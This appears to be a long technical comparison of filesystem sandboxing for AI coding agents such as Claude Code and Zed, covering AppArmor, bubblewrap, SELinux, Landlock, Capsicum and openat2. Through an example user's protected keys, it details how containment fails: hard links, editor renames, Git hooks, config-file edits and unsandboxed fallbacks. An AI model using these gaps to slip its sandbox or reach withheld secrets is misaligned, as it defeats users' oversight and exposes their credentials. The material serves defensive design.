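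The host can also replace a file after the mount is in place. Suppose Ana saves new keys in her own editor during a long test run in the sandbox, and the editor renames its temporary file over `secrets.env`. Since version 3.18, Linux has allowed this kind of rename even if the file is a mount point in another view, and it removes the mount from that view. The empty cover would disappear, and the tests could read the new keys until the command ended. The next command would get a new view with a new cover.

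The opposite happens if the sandbox starts from an empty tree and mounts one host file into it. After the host replaces the file, the mount keeps pointing to the old inode. The program then reads stale contents, and anything it writes goes to a file that no longer has a name on the host. Both outcomes follow from how Linux handles mounts, but I would test either one in a particular product before relying on it.

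### The sandboxes in Claude Code and Zed

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* introduced Claude Code's opt-in sandbox on 20 October 2025. With the sandbox on, shell commands can write to the working directory, any directories the user has added to the session, and a temporary directory. They can read almost every file on the computer, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws/credentials`, according to the June 2026 edition of Anthropic's documentation page *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

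Four lists of paths adjust these defaults:

| Setting | Effect on shell commands |
|---|---|
| `allowWrite` | Opens further paths for writing |
| `denyWrite` | Blocks writing, even to paths that `allowWrite` covers |
| `denyRead` | Blocks reading |
| `allowRead` | Reopens paths inside an area that `denyRead` closes |

The documented precedence for reads has changed. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Sandboxing* gave `allowRead` priority over `denyRead`, and the University of Vermont gives its users the same rule. By October, Anthropic's documentation gave priority to the narrower path. If Ana denies reads in her home directory, allows them in `/home/ana/shop` and then denies `secrets.env` in that folder, her keys are readable under the May rule but not under the October one. It's unclear whether Anthropic changed the program or only corrected the description, so anyone with an older version should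 test this combination.

Ana only has to write the denial once, because Claude Code merges its permission rules into the sandbox configuration. `Read(secrets.env)` therefore restricts both the file tools and the shell. Sandbox settings use a different notation from permission rules, though, in which a single leading slash is enough to mark an absolute path.

Zed's sandbox, as documented in August 2026, covers the terminal and web-fetching tools of its own agent. Like Claude Code, it uses Seatbelt or bubblewrap, lets commands read most of the file system and limits writes to the open project and temporary storage. It is stricter than Claude Code about Git. Sandboxed commands can read the `.git` directory but can't write to it, even with approval, so an ordinary `git commit` has to run outside the sandbox. Claude Code protects only the hooks and the configuration file inside `.git`, so its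 agent can commit.

Zed also guards against a script redirecting a path after Ana approves it but before the harness mounts it in the sandbox. On Linux, Zed opens the approved path and keeps the handle, which pins the inode. The guarantee is weaker for files on a Windows drive that a Linux sandbox reaches through the Windows Subsystem for Linux, because the underlying Windows file may change while the Linux inode stays the same. Zed's developers haven't managed to exploit this weakness in their own tests.

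Claude Code and Zed can both end up running commands without a sandbox. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, the default AppArmor policy stops bubblewrap from creating the private view it needs until the user installs a profile for bubblewrap. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without one unless Ana sets `failIfUnavailable`. Zed may do the same, with a warning in the tool's output.

### Child processes and tools outside the sandbox

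The kernel attaches these restrictions to processes, and a new process inherits its parent's user account, AppArmor profile and mount view. When `make test` starts a compiler and a test runner, both have the same limits as the shell, and the harness doesn't need to recognise either. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends operating-system controls for this reason.

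An AppArmor profile can exempt a child program from inheriting it, either by assigning the child a different profile or, with the mode `ux`, by letting it run with none. According to the manual, a profile using `ux` provides "negligible security".

A sandboxed program may also send a request to a process that was already running outside the sandbox. For example, the Docker service accepts commands through a socket, a channel between local programs. It can start containers with access to the host's files, and those containers inherit their limits from Docker, not from the agent's shell. Zed blocks access to such sockets. Anthropic warns that allowing the Docker socket effectively gives a command access to the host. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need it may list its commands under `excludedCommands`, which lets them run with the user's full access.

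Claude Code runs its file tools, hooks, local Model Context Protocol servers, language servers (programs that analyse code for an editor) and various helper commands outside the sandbox. It may also offer to rerun a failed command there. To put every part of Claude Code behind one boundary, Ana would have to run the whole program in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's standalone sandbox. Zed's boundary excludes language servers, extensions, its built-in Git client, the ordinary terminal and external agents that run in Zed.

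### Writes that grant more than a write

Git can run scripts called hooks at certain moments, such as just before a commit. They are ordinary files in `.git/hooks`, inside the project where Ana's agent may write, so the sandbox's rules allow the agent to create one. The next time Ana commits from her own terminal, outside the sandbox, Git runs that hook with all her permissions, and it can read `secrets.env` or change files anywhere in her home directory.

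A permission is an operation that the rules let a process carry out itself. The process's authority is everything it can bring about with that operation, including what other programs do in response. Permission to write a hook therefore carries much more authority than permission to write `README.md`, even though both only allow writing a text file.

Agent settings work the same way, since they can define the agent's hooks, which often run outside the sandbox. Files such as `CLAUDE.md` and `.cursorrules` contain instructions that the model follows, so one injected edit can influence every later session. If someone commits the altered file, it can affect everyone who clones the repository. NVIDIA therefore makes configuration files an exception to the rule that an agent may write freely in its workspace. It wants harnesses to block the agent from writing to these files wherever they are, even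 with the user's approval, so that users make any changes themselves.

Claude Code's sandbox partly meets NVIDIA's standard. It denies writes to its settings, skills and hooks, to the file that lists Model Context Protocol servers, to shell startup files and to the configuration directories of two common editors, even if an `allowWrite` entry covers them. But `CLAUDE.md` isn't on Anthropic's list, and a user can still approve a rerun outside the sandbox. Zed points out a gap in its own protection of `.git`. The agent can create a second repository inside the project and control all of that repository's settings, including those that name programs for Git to run. Some shell prompts run Git each time they appear, so Ana might trigger such a program just by entering the directory.

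NVIDIA's rule is sensible for files that a coding task seldom needs to change. It's harder to apply to a `Makefile`, because it contains commands and Ana may have asked the agent to edit it. Zed gives `Makefile` edits as an example, along with Rust macros that a language server runs automatically when the project is open. Ana will also run `app.py` later. A list of protected names can't separate harmless edits from harmful ones in these files. Ana can review the changes before she runs them. She can also run the shop in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do even if she misses something.

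### Results on the six cases

In this comparison, Ana's rules block reading and writing `secrets.env`, but allow writing elsewhere in the project and reading other files. The bubblewrap column assumes that the whole host file system is visible in the sandbox. The results cover shell commands in the sandbox and files that exist when each case begins. The hard-link result for Seatbelt is inferred from its use of paths.

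| Case | AppArmor | Seatbelt | Bubblewrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Hard link | Wrong: `old/env.bak` is readable | Probably wrong | Wrong: the cover hides only `secrets.env` |
| Rename | Correct for a rename by the agent, wrong for one by Ana | Same as AppArmor | Same as AppArmor, once the next command starts |
| Replacement on save | Partly correct: the new file is closed, but the temporary file needs its own rule | Same as AppArmor | Partly correct: a running command may also see the new file |
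| Second mount | Wrong for reading unless a rule names `/workspace` | Does not arise in this form | Wrong for reading unless the view omits or covers the second copy |
| Outside build files | Correct once Ana allows the cache directory | Same as AppArmor | Same as AppArmor |

Sandboxing improves most on the harness's file rules in the last case. The sandboxed build fails at first, and Ana can then add the build tool's own subdirectory of `~/.cache` to `allowWrite`. If she uses Anthropic's standalone sandbox on Linux, she must create that subdirectory before the session starts, because write grants there apply only to existing paths.

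Bubblewrap handles the second mount best, provided the view is small. If `/home/ana/shop` is the only part of Ana's files in the view, `/workspace/secrets.env` is absent and can't be read. But the list of mounts must then include every compiler, library and settings file the build needs, which is presumably why both Claude Code and Zed start by making nearly everything readable.

The existing hard link defeats AppArmor and bubblewrap for the same reason. Ana can search for other hard links to inode 4102 and deny access to each one, but she would have to repeat the search whenever a program outside the sandbox might have created another.

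## Rules attached to the file or directory itself

All of a file's hard links point to the same inode, so a rule attached to the inode covers every name. SELinux does this with a label on each file. It blocks access to `old/env.bak` along with `secrets.env`, but the keys can lose that protection when Ana saves a new version. Landlock, a newer Linux mechanism, attaches rules to particular directories and files, but access also depends on where the requested file sits beneath them.

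### SELinux: a type for each file

SELinux (Security-Enhanced Linux) began at the US National Security Agency and, like AppArmor, provides mandatory access control. Its main method is type enforcement, in which each process runs in a domain, each file has a type, and a policy lists what processes in a given domain may do to files of a given type. A file's type is part of its label, which the file system stores as an extended attribute (a name and value attached to the inode), according to Linux Journal's *Filesystem Labeling in SELinux*. In the label `unconfined_u:object_r:user_home_t:s0`, the type is the third part, `user_home_t`.

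A simplified policy for the shop, without the rules for programs and system files, could look like this:

```
type agent_t;          # domain of the commands the agent runs
type shop_file_t;      # ordinary project files and directories
type shop_secret_t;    # the payment keys

allow agent_t user_home_t:file  { open read };
allow agent_t shop_file_t:dir   { open read search write add_name remove_name };
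allow agent_t shop_file_t:file  { open read write create rename unlink };
```

SELinux refuses anything the policy doesn't allow. No rule gives `agent_t` access to `shop_secret_t`, so the agent can't read, rename or delete the keys. The policy contains no paths, but each file still needs a type, and administrators usually assign types with a list of path patterns.

A process enters a domain by running a program whose file has a suitable type. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* gives the example of `passwd`, which has the type `passwd_exec_t` and needs access to the password file `/etc/shadow`. Users can change their passwords through this program but can't open the file themselves. Ana might want a similar arrangement for her tests, with the shop running in its own domain that can read `shop_secret_t`, because the shop needs the payment keys but the agent may not see them. But the agent edits `app.py`,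 so it could make the shop print the keys. The arrangement is safe for `passwd` only because ordinary users can't change that program.

Red Hat's *Security-Enhanced Linux* says that administrators define the policy and users can't change it at their discretion, so an agent running under Ana's account can't relax it. For the same reason, a harness can't install its own SELinux rules without an administrator's help, which may explain why none of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared uses SELinux as its sandbox.

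### How files gain and lose labels

If Ana renames `secrets.env` to `notes.txt`, the inode keeps its label, so the agent still can't read the file. Copying is different because a copy has a new inode. Red Hat's *Maintaining SELinux Labels* demonstrates this with a file from a home directory. Moving the file into a web server's directory leaves its type as `user_home_t`, so the server can't read it. Copying it there instead gives the copy the directory's type, `httpd_sys_content_t`, so the server can read the copy. Copying over an existing file changes its contents but normally keeps its label.

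Red Hat therefore advises copying files rather than moving them, so that they get labels suited to their new location. But if Ana copies her keys by running `cp secrets.env keys.txt` in her own terminal, the copy gets the type `shop_file_t` and the agent can read it. The archiving program `tar` also drops labels unless the user sets an option to keep them.

A new file normally inherits the type of its directory. Red Hat's *File Name Transition* describes three ways to override this. A policy rule can choose another type when a process from a certain domain creates a file in a certain kind of directory. Some programs, such as the package manager `rpm`, look up the correct label and ask the kernel to apply it. A policy rule can also take the new file's name into account:

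```
type_transition unconfined_t shop_file_t:file shop_secret_t "secrets.env";
```

On many systems, an ordinary login session runs in the domain `unconfined_t`. A rule for that domain can give the protected type to any `secrets.env` that Ana creates in the project. Paris (2010) proposed this kind of rule in *fs/vfs/security* because the kernel couldn't distinguish creating `/etc/shadow` from creating `/etc/passwd`, a list of accounts in the same directory. The rule compares only the last part of the path, which must match exactly, and it applies only when a process creates the file.

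This rule is too narrow for the way many editors save. Suppose Ana's editor writes new keys to `secrets.env.tmp` and then renames that file over `secrets.env`. The temporary name doesn't match the rule, so the file inherits the label `shop_file_t` and keeps it after the rename. The agent can now read the new keys in `secrets.env`. `old/env.bak` still points to the old inode, so SELinux still protects the old keys.

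Linux developers argued in 2007 about who should solve this problem. David Safford pointed out that SELinux used a helper program, `restorecond`, to repair the labels of files such as `/etc/resolv.conf` after other programs had recreated them. MacMillan (2007), in *Re: AppArmor FAQ*, called the helper "just a hack". He wanted applications to copy the label from the file they had read, or to write their output into separate directories where it would inherit the right label. The helper acts only after the new file appears, so the agent could read Ana's keys in the meantime. A separate directory is safer because, if the keys are in `shop/private` and that directory has the type `shop_secret_t`, both the temporary file and the final one inherit that type.

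Repairing labels can also remove protection. The tool `restorecon` looks up the default label for a path and applies it to the file. If an administrator runs it on `old/env.bak`, and the default for that path is `shop_file_t`, the shared inode gets that type and the keys become readable under both names. Running `restorecon` on `notes.txt` can likewise replace the label that file kept when it was renamed.

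### Landlock: rules made from a handle

Unlike SELinux, Landlock doesn't need an administrator. An ordinary process can use it to restrict itself and any processes it later starts. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), the kernel's documentation, explains how. The process first lists the operations to control, such as reading and writing files, and the kernel will refuse these unless a rule allows them. The process then opens a directory or file and passes the handle to the kernel, together with the operations to allow there. Finally, it gives up the ability to gain privileges from the programs it runs, then applies the rules to itself.

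A set of rules for Ana's agent might contain:

```
handle to /                 read
handle to /home/ana/shop    read, write, truncate, create, remove
```

The path matters only when the process opens the directory. After that, the rule applies to the directory itself. If Ana renames `shop` to `store` during a build, the build can still write to it, and a new directory called `shop` gets no write permission from the old rule.

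When the build tries to write `config/prices.json`, the kernel finds the file and walks up from it through `config`, `shop`, `ana` and `home` to the root. It permits the write if any rule along that path allows it, and the rule on `shop` does. A write through the symbolic link `config/settings.json` fails because the kernel starts from the real file in `/home/ana/shared` and never passes through `shop`.

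Rules within a set can only add permissions, so Ana can't exempt `secrets.env` from the rule on `/` that allows reading everywhere. To hide the file, she must remove every read rule on the directories above it and list what the agent may read instead, such as the system's libraries, `app.py` and `config`. Salaün recommends placing rules as low in the tree as possible. This is hard to do for a coding agent, which might need almost any tool on the machine, because a build fails whenever it needs a file that Ana left out.

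### Moves, mounts and restrictions that stay

A file's location affects who can use it, so a restricted process could gain access by moving a file. Landlock has a right called REFER for renaming or linking a file from one directory to another, and both directories must grant it. The process also needs permission to create files in the destination and, for a rename, to remove them from the source. Even then, Landlock refuses the operation if the file would gain any permission it didn't have before. The agent therefore can't make the shared settings file writable by linking it into the project.

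Landlock denies REFER, the right to move files between directories, by default, even if the process never listed it as a right to control. If the harness doesn't grant it, a build may be able to write throughout the project but not move files between its directories. REFER also doesn't restrict Ana, whose programs run outside the sandbox. If she moves her keys from a closed directory into one the agent may read, the agent can read them.

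A rule made from `/home/ana/shop` also applies to its bind mount at `/workspace`, but a rule on `/home/ana` doesn't, because the kernel never passes through Ana's home directory as it walks up from `/workspace/app.py`. Salaün also describes a flaw, since fixed, in how the kernel handled directories moved out of the part of the tree a bind mount showed. After such a move, the kernel combined the rules from both places incorrectly, so a restricted process could widen its access by renaming or linking files.

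OverlayFS, which container systems often use, combines several directory layers into one merged tree. Landlock treats the layers and the merged tree as separate sets of files, so a rule for one has no effect on the other. A harness in a container therefore has to open the directories in the tree that the agent will use.

As with AppArmor, a handle opened before the restriction still works, so the harness should close any handle to `secrets.env` before it starts a build.

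A process can't remove a set of Landlock rules once it has applied them. It can add another set, and an operation must then pass both. A harness can stay unrestricted and apply Landlock only to the process it starts for each command. If a build is already running when Ana approves writes to `~/.cache`, that build can't receive the permission, so the harness has to start a new build.

Landlock also can't currently stop a process from changing a file's permission bits, owner or extended attributes, although the usual Unix checks still apply. A build that can write only inside the project could therefore remove the permission bits from one of Ana's files elsewhere and lock her programs out of it. This would break Ana's rule even though the file's contents were unchanged. Landlock couldn't control truncation, which can empty a file, until the third version of its interface. That version arrived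 with Linux 6.2, the minimum that Cursor gives for its sandbox. The ninth version added control over connections to sockets such as Docker's.

Of the coding agents compared earlier, Cursor uses Landlock as its main file restriction on Linux, and Codex uses it as a fallback.

### Data, names and the dispute over AppArmor

SELinux developers were among the strongest critics when AppArmor's developers proposed adding it to the kernel in 2006. Their main objection was the one the `old/env.bak` example illustrates. LWN's *The AppArmor debate begins* explained it using `/etc/shadow`.

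The argument for labels is that a rule belongs on the file itself, because leaked data does the same harm whatever the file was called, and whoever writes the rule may not know all of the file's names. MacMillan gave the example of his private SSH keys, which need protection "regardless of the file name". Morris (2007), in the same thread, added that Unix already stores owners and permission bits in the inode. He saw ordinary file permissions as a simple kind of label, and AppArmor, rather than labels, as the departure from tradition.

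AppArmor's defenders argued from how programs use files. Johansen (2007) pointed out in *AppArmor FAQ* that the login program opens `/etc/passwd` and depends on finding a valid list of accounts there. Cowan, another AppArmor developer, gave the example of `/etc/resolv.conf`, which lists the servers that programs use to look up internet addresses. The same text has no effect in a file that no program reads. If an attacker puts a different file at that name, programs will trust the new file, and a label on the old inode won't protect them.

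A file name may also need protection before the file exists. Cowan (2008), in *Hooks for SAKURA and TOMOYO*, observed that a path rule can forbid the creation of `/etc/hosts`, but a missing file can't carry a label. An administrator using labels would have to create an empty file or write more complicated rules for `/etc`. The name-based labelling rules that Paris later proposed reduce this difficulty by adding part of the path approach to SELinux.

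Morris disputed the premise that a name reliably leads to the right file. Links, separate mount views and mistakes can change which file a program receives. David Lang, commenting on LWN's article, argued that this is a problem for SELinux too. If someone changes what `/etc/shadow` refers to, SELinux still protects the old file while every program uses the new one. Another reader replied that this attack is harder than one using a hard link, because replacing `/etc/shadow` requires control over `/etc`, while making a hard link requires only a writable directory on the same file system. That reply is weaker for a coding agent, which can usually add and replace names throughout the project.

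The two sides also meant different things by integrity, which is the protection of data from improper changes. Cowan assumed that an administrator who allows a program to write `/etc/resolv.conf` intends the result. Smalley (2007), also in the thread, argued that integrity depends on where data comes from and where it goes. An untrusted program may write something that a trusted program later reads, even if both follow their own rules. Persistent labels can record where the data came from as it passes between programs.

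Smalley's argument applies to agents that write Git hooks. An administrator could assign the type `agent_output_t` to every file the agent creates and forbid Git, when Ana runs it, from executing files of that type. This would block a new hook wherever the agent put it. But Ana's terminal would have to run in a restricted domain, and a hook that the agent edited in place would keep its old label, so Git could still run it. Ana would also need a way to approve the agent's legitimate programs. Casey Schaufler, whom MacMillan quotes, said that SELinux needs a complete policy to be effective and counted that requirement as an advantage for path rules.

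By 2008 Cowan accepted that both approaches had built-in weaknesses. Because a label covers many files, a rule for only some of them, such as the Perl scripts in a web directory, requires a new label. He thought prohibitions worked badly in path systems because one file can have many names. That weakness matters for coding agents, whose settings often combine a broad permission with a few prohibitions. Ana's rule, which opens the project except for `secrets.env`, is the sort Cowan expected to fail.

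The label argument fits `secrets.env` better, since leaking the payment keys from `old/env.bak` would do just as much damage. The path argument is better for `.git/config` because Git follows whatever settings it finds at that path, so the rule must cover a replacement file and work even if the file doesn't exist yet. Ana's keys also need some protection by name, because when her editor replaces `secrets.env`, only the name connects the new inode with the old one.

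*TOMOYO Linux and pathname-based security* (Corbet, 2008) reports that Linus Torvalds ruled path-based security modules acceptable. Linux now includes both AppArmor, which is path-based, and SELinux, which is label-based.

### Identifying a program by its contents

A rule can also identify a program by a cryptographic hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents. The rule then matches the program and any exact copy of it, regardless of name or directory. A rule based on an inode or a label might miss the copy. Application-control systems use hash rules to decide which programs may run.

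Any change to the file gives a different hash. If Ana allows one version of a compiler by its hash, an updated version can't run until she approves it. A ban on a program's hash stops working once a single byte of the program changes. Builds constantly produce new programs, so a list of approved hashes would block the tests the agent has just compiled.

Approving an interpreter such as Python by its hash approves any script the agent gives it. When the agent runs `python3 test.py`, the kernel starts the Python interpreter, whose hash stays the same whatever `test.py` contains. Hashing the scripts too could still miss code that Python takes from the command line or from a file it opens later.

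### Results on the six cases

For SELinux, the comparison uses the policy above, with the keys still at the top of the project and an editor that doesn't copy labels. For Landlock, Ana has no rule on `/`, `/home/ana` or `shop`. She allows read and write access to `app.py`, `config` and `old`, and read access to the system directories the build needs.

| Case | SELinux | Landlock |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Correct: the shared file's type doesn't allow writing | Correct: no rule above the shared file allows writing |
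| Hard link | Correct: both names lead to the same label | Wrong: the rule on `old` makes `old/env.bak` readable |
| Rename | Correct until someone resets the label | Correct for `notes.txt` at the top of the project; wrong if Ana moves it into `config` |
| Replacement on save | Wrong: the temporary file and the new `secrets.env` get the ordinary project type | Correct: no rule covers either file |
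| Second mount | Correct: the label is the same at `/workspace` | Correct for a bind mount |
| Outside build files | Correct once an administrator gives the cache subdirectory a suitable type | Correct once Ana adds a rule for the cache subdirectory, which must already exist |

Landlock's good results depend on Ana's narrow list. If she allows reading across the whole disk, as several agent sandboxes do by default, Landlock doesn't block reads of `secrets.env` in any of these cases. With the narrow list, however, the rule for `app.py` belongs to one inode, so when an editor outside the sandbox saves by replacing the file, a running build can no longer open `app.py`. The next build can open it only if the harness makes a new rule from the new file.

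## Capabilities in operating systems: references that carry permission

The harness gives Landlock a handle to make a rule, but the build still opens files by path. In a capability system, the build holds the handle itself and has no other way to reach a file. The reference that identifies the file is also the permission to use it, so the build can't open a file just by naming it. Capabilities are hard to use in practice mostly because ordinary compilers and shells are written on the assumption that any program can look up any path.

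### What counts as a capability

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability" in 1966. Shapiro (2004), in *Thinking About Capabilities*, gives their definition as a pair: the name of an object and a set of access rights. An object capability must also be a reference that programs can't forge. A program can start with such a reference, get one by creating an object, or receive one from another program. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, add that the sender must have references to both the object and the recipient. For example, a harness can give a build access to `app.py` only if it has references to both the file and the build. Two programs can't share anything if no chain of references connects them.

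By contrast, the system stores an access-control list with the file, and the list names the users who may read or write it. The program still has to identify the file by some other means, usually a path. These lists normally name user accounts because running programs start and stop too quickly to list. Ana's editor, her agent and a hostile test script therefore all match the same entry. Anderson (2017), in *A Comparison of Unix Sandboxing Techniques*, argues that people now need finer control than this, such as the ability to share a single contact.

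A path string identifies a file but grants nothing, so access depends on the program's ambient authority.

A bearer token, such as the secret key for a web service, grants access to whoever has the text, so access can leak through a log file or a model's output. A program sees a Unix handle as a small number, such as 4, which is a position in a table that the kernel keeps for that process. Printing the number in a log therefore gives nobody access to the file.

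A long dispute arose from the difference between tokens and references. In 1984, Boebert argued that capability systems couldn't stop secrets from reaching less trusted programs, because one program could write a capability into shared memory and another could read it out. Miller and colleagues accept this for systems that can't distinguish capabilities from data. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so they can let one program pass data to another without letting it pass permissions.

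Miller and colleagues consider Unix handles to be nearly object capabilities. One difference is that processes pass handles to each other through sockets, and ordinary file permissions determine who may connect to a socket. A more serious difference for Ana is that a process with a handle also keeps its ambient authority, so giving a build a handle to `app.py` doesn't restrict the build if it can still open every other file by path.

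### The confused deputy

The best-known argument for capabilities comes from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, published the story in 1988, changing only inessential details:

1. Users ran a compiler stored in the directory SYSX, and could give it the name of a file for debugging output.
2. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file called STAT, in the same directory. To make this possible, Tymshare gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.
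3. SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records.
4. A user gave the compiler BILL's full name as the place for the debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open that name for writing. The system found that the compiler had the licence and agreed.

The compiler overwrote the billing records, although the user had no permission to write to them. It had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which to use for a given file.

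Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write output to SYSX, but its programmers wrote the output code before that directory name existed, and some users had good reason to put output there. It could protect only BILL, but someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. This solved the compiler's problem, but other programs needed more than two authorities, and resources other than files had their own access rules. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

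With capabilities, the compiler would hold a reference to STAT and to nothing else in SYSX. The user would pass it a reference to the output file instead of the file's name. The user could not make the compiler overwrite BILL, because the user has no reference that permits writing to it. The compiler would write statistics through one reference and debugging output through the other, so the reference used would determine which authority applies to each write.

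Unix shells already pass references that carry permission when they redirect input and output. The command `cp app.py copy.py` gives `cp` two names, and `cp` opens the files with all of Ana's permissions. In `cat < app.py > copy.py`, the shell opens both files and gives `cat` only the handles. The copy would succeed even if `cat` had no permission to open anything.

Passing references doesn't prevent every confusion. A badly written compiler could still send debugging output through its reference to STAT. Miller and colleagues point out that a program can still be tricked in the same way if it tries each of its permissions until one works, even when it can tell them apart.

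The confused deputy problem also returns when a deputy is given a reference that covers too much. If Tymshare had given the compiler a reference to the whole SYSX directory, and the compiler had looked up the file name the user supplied there, it would still have overwritten BILL. A harness has the same problem when it holds a handle to `shop` and looks up a path from the model beneath it. The lookup can't leave the project, but the model can still reach `secrets.env` because that file is inside the project.

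### Capsicum: removing the other routes

Capsicum, a capability system for FreeBSD, turns ordinary handles into usable capabilities by taking the ambient authority away. Watson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Capsicum*, describe two additions to the kernel, a restricted state called capability mode and handles with limited rights. If Ana's harness ran on FreeBSD, it could prepare a process like this:

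```
project = open("/home/ana/shop")             ordinary lookup
limit project to: look up, read, write, create
enter capability mode

openat(project, "app.py")                    allowed
openat(project, "../.ssh/id_ed25519")        refused: leaves the directory
openat(project, "/home/ana/shop/app.py")     refused: absolute path
open("app.py")                               refused: no handle given
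```

After the process enters capability mode, it can open files by name only with `openat`, which looks up a path starting from a directory handle. The kernel refuses the absolute path, even though the process may open the file it leads to, because an absolute path starts from the root directory and the process has no handle to that directory. Capability mode also cuts off other system-wide names, such as process numbers and network addresses. Child processes inherit the restriction, and nothing can lift it.

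Capsicum Linux (2015), a blog about a Linux version of Capsicum, discusses the problem of how a program gets its first capability if it can't name anything. In a pure capability system, every reference derives from an initial one that covers the whole machine. Capsicum solves the problem by letting a program start as a normal Unix program, open what it needs and then give up the ability to open anything else by path. The program can still receive more handles through a socket while it runs.

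Handles need limited rights because a process with a plain read-only Unix handle can still change the file's permission bits. Capsicum divides the possible operations into roughly sixty rights. According to FreeBSD's *RIGHTS(4)*, a file opened through a directory handle inherits that handle's rights, and a process can remove rights but never add any. A harness can therefore keep a writable handle to the project and pass a read-only one to a test runner. Passing on fewer rights than one holds is called attenuation.

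The rule about `..` shows how hard it is to confine a lookup to one directory. Watson and colleagues at first banned `..` completely because they had found that two cooperating processes could evade a simple check for leaving the top directory by moving directories during a lookup. Belousov (2016), in *svn commit*, added a safer method. The kernel records each directory it passes through and allows `..` only if it leads back to one of them. He left the feature off at first, and a later change to FreeBSD turned it on. According to the current manual, FreeBSD forbids only those `..` parts and symbolic links that would lead out of the starting directory, along with all symbolic links to absolute paths.

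### Opening one file beneath a handle on Linux

Linux never adopted Capsicum, but since version 5.6 it has had `openat2`, which puts similar limits on a single lookup. According to the Linux manual page *openat2(2)*, it is mainly meant for trusted programs that open paths from untrusted sources. A harness's file tool is such a program, because it receives its paths from a model.

Suppose the harness has a handle to the directory `/home/ana/shop` (inode 4100). To handle the model's request to edit `config/settings.json`, the harness calls `openat2` with that handle and the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which confines the lookup to the directory tree under `shop`.

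| Step | What the kernel examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The start of the path | No leading slash, so the lookup begins at inode 4100 |
| 2 | The entry `config` in inode 4100 | The process may search this directory, and the entry leads to inode 4160, a directory beneath the start |
| 3 | The entry `settings.json` in inode 4160 | It leads to inode 4161, a symbolic link |
| 4 | The text of the link | It begins with a slash, so the kernel refuses the request |

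If the entry had been an ordinary file, the kernel would have checked its permission bits and returned a handle. The kernel does the checks and opens the file in one operation, which closes the gap between check and use. If a script replaces `config` with a link to `/home/ana/shared` before step 2, the kernel finds the link and refuses to follow it. If the script does so after step 2, the kernel has already reached the real directory and continues from there.

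Other flags treat the same request differently:

| Flag | Result for `config/settings.json` |
|---|---|
| None | Opens the shared file |
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Refuses, because the link leads outside |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Refuses, as it would for a link between two project files |
| `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | Treats `shop` as the root, looks for `home/ana/shared/settings.json` inside it and finds nothing |
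| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Opens the shared file if it is on the same mount as the project, and refuses otherwise |

`RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` blocks any path that crosses a mount point, including a bind mount. The manual warns against using it or `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` everywhere, because symbolic links and bind mounts are common and working programs would break. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` suits a coding project better because it still allows links that stay inside the project, though it blocks paths that leave and come back, such as `../shop/app.py`. If other processes move directories while the kernel handles a `..`, the call may fail with an error indicating that the harness can try again.

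Unlike capability mode, `openat2` restricts only the call that uses it. The harness keeps all of Ana's permissions, so a single `open` call left elsewhere in its code by mistake can bypass the limit.

### WASI's preopened directories

WebAssembly is a format for portable programs that run inside another program, called a runtime. They can't call the kernel directly, only the functions that the runtime supplies. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) defines a standard set of these functions, including some for files. Before the program starts, the runtime opens the directories the user has listed, called preopened directories, and passes their handles to the program. To open a file, the program supplies one of these handles and a relative path.

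Most programs use full paths, so WASI's C library translates them into requests relative to directory handles. It keeps a list that pairs each preopened directory's handle with a name, such as `/project`. When the program opens `/project/app.py`, the library finds the handle for `/project` and requests `app.py` beneath it. The path is only a local name for a file the program can already reach through that handle.

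This gives Ana a Capsicum-like arrangement on any system with a suitable runtime. CloudABI, an earlier attempt, built a portable environment on Capsicum, but according to Wikipedia's *Capsicum (Unix)*, its developers abandoned it in 2020 for lack of interest, in favour of WASI. WASI is hard to use for builds because someone must first compile each tool to WebAssembly, and WASI's early versions have no function for starting another program, which `make` does constantly.

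### Directory handles and file handles

File handles and directory handles behave differently when names change. A file handle stays with its inode, so if Ana's editor saves new keys by renaming a temporary file over `secrets.env`, a process that already has the file open keeps reading the old keys.

A directory handle keeps referring to the same directory, but the process still looks up names inside it. After the same save, a process that opens `secrets.env` through a handle to `shop` gets the new keys. Capabilities therefore limit which files a process can reach by name without removing names altogether, and the questions about hard links and renames still apply within a directory.

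An agent with a writable handle to `app.py` alone can save its work by overwriting the file in place, but a crash during the write could damage the file. It can't save by replacement without a handle to the directory. A bubblewrap mount of that one file has the same drawback. According to Dawidek's manual page, Capsicum requires a further right on the destination directory if a rename will remove an existing file. A harness could withhold that right so that the agent can add files without replacing any, but then ordinary saves by replacement would fail too.

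A narrow file handle thus conflicts with a common way of saving. The harness can resolve this by replacing the file itself. The agent sends the new contents to the harness, which has the directory handle. The harness writes them to a temporary file, renames it over the original and passes back a handle to the new inode.

### Grants by selecting a file

Someone still has to decide which handles a program gets. *Objects as secure capabilities* (Duffy, 2015) describes an operating system in which each program came with a manifest requesting its initial capabilities. That works for a settings file with a fixed location, but a manifest written in advance can't name the document a user will want to open tomorrow.

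A powerbox grants permissions based on the user's ordinary actions. When a program needs to open a file, it asks the system to show a file chooser. The chooser runs as a separate process with the user's permissions, so it can list every file, but the program cannot. The user selects a file, and the chooser opens it and passes the program a handle. Because selecting the file also grants access to it, the system doesn't need to ask for permission separately.

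Linux desktops offer this through portals, which are services that sandboxed applications call. The file portal also supports applications that save by creating a temporary file and renaming it over the original. It presents the chosen file in a small virtual directory where the application can do this, and makes the same change on the real disk. User-driven access control, a research design from 2012, extends the idea to cameras and location data. The system itself draws the camera button inside an application, so a click on it is reliable evidence that the user wants a picture.

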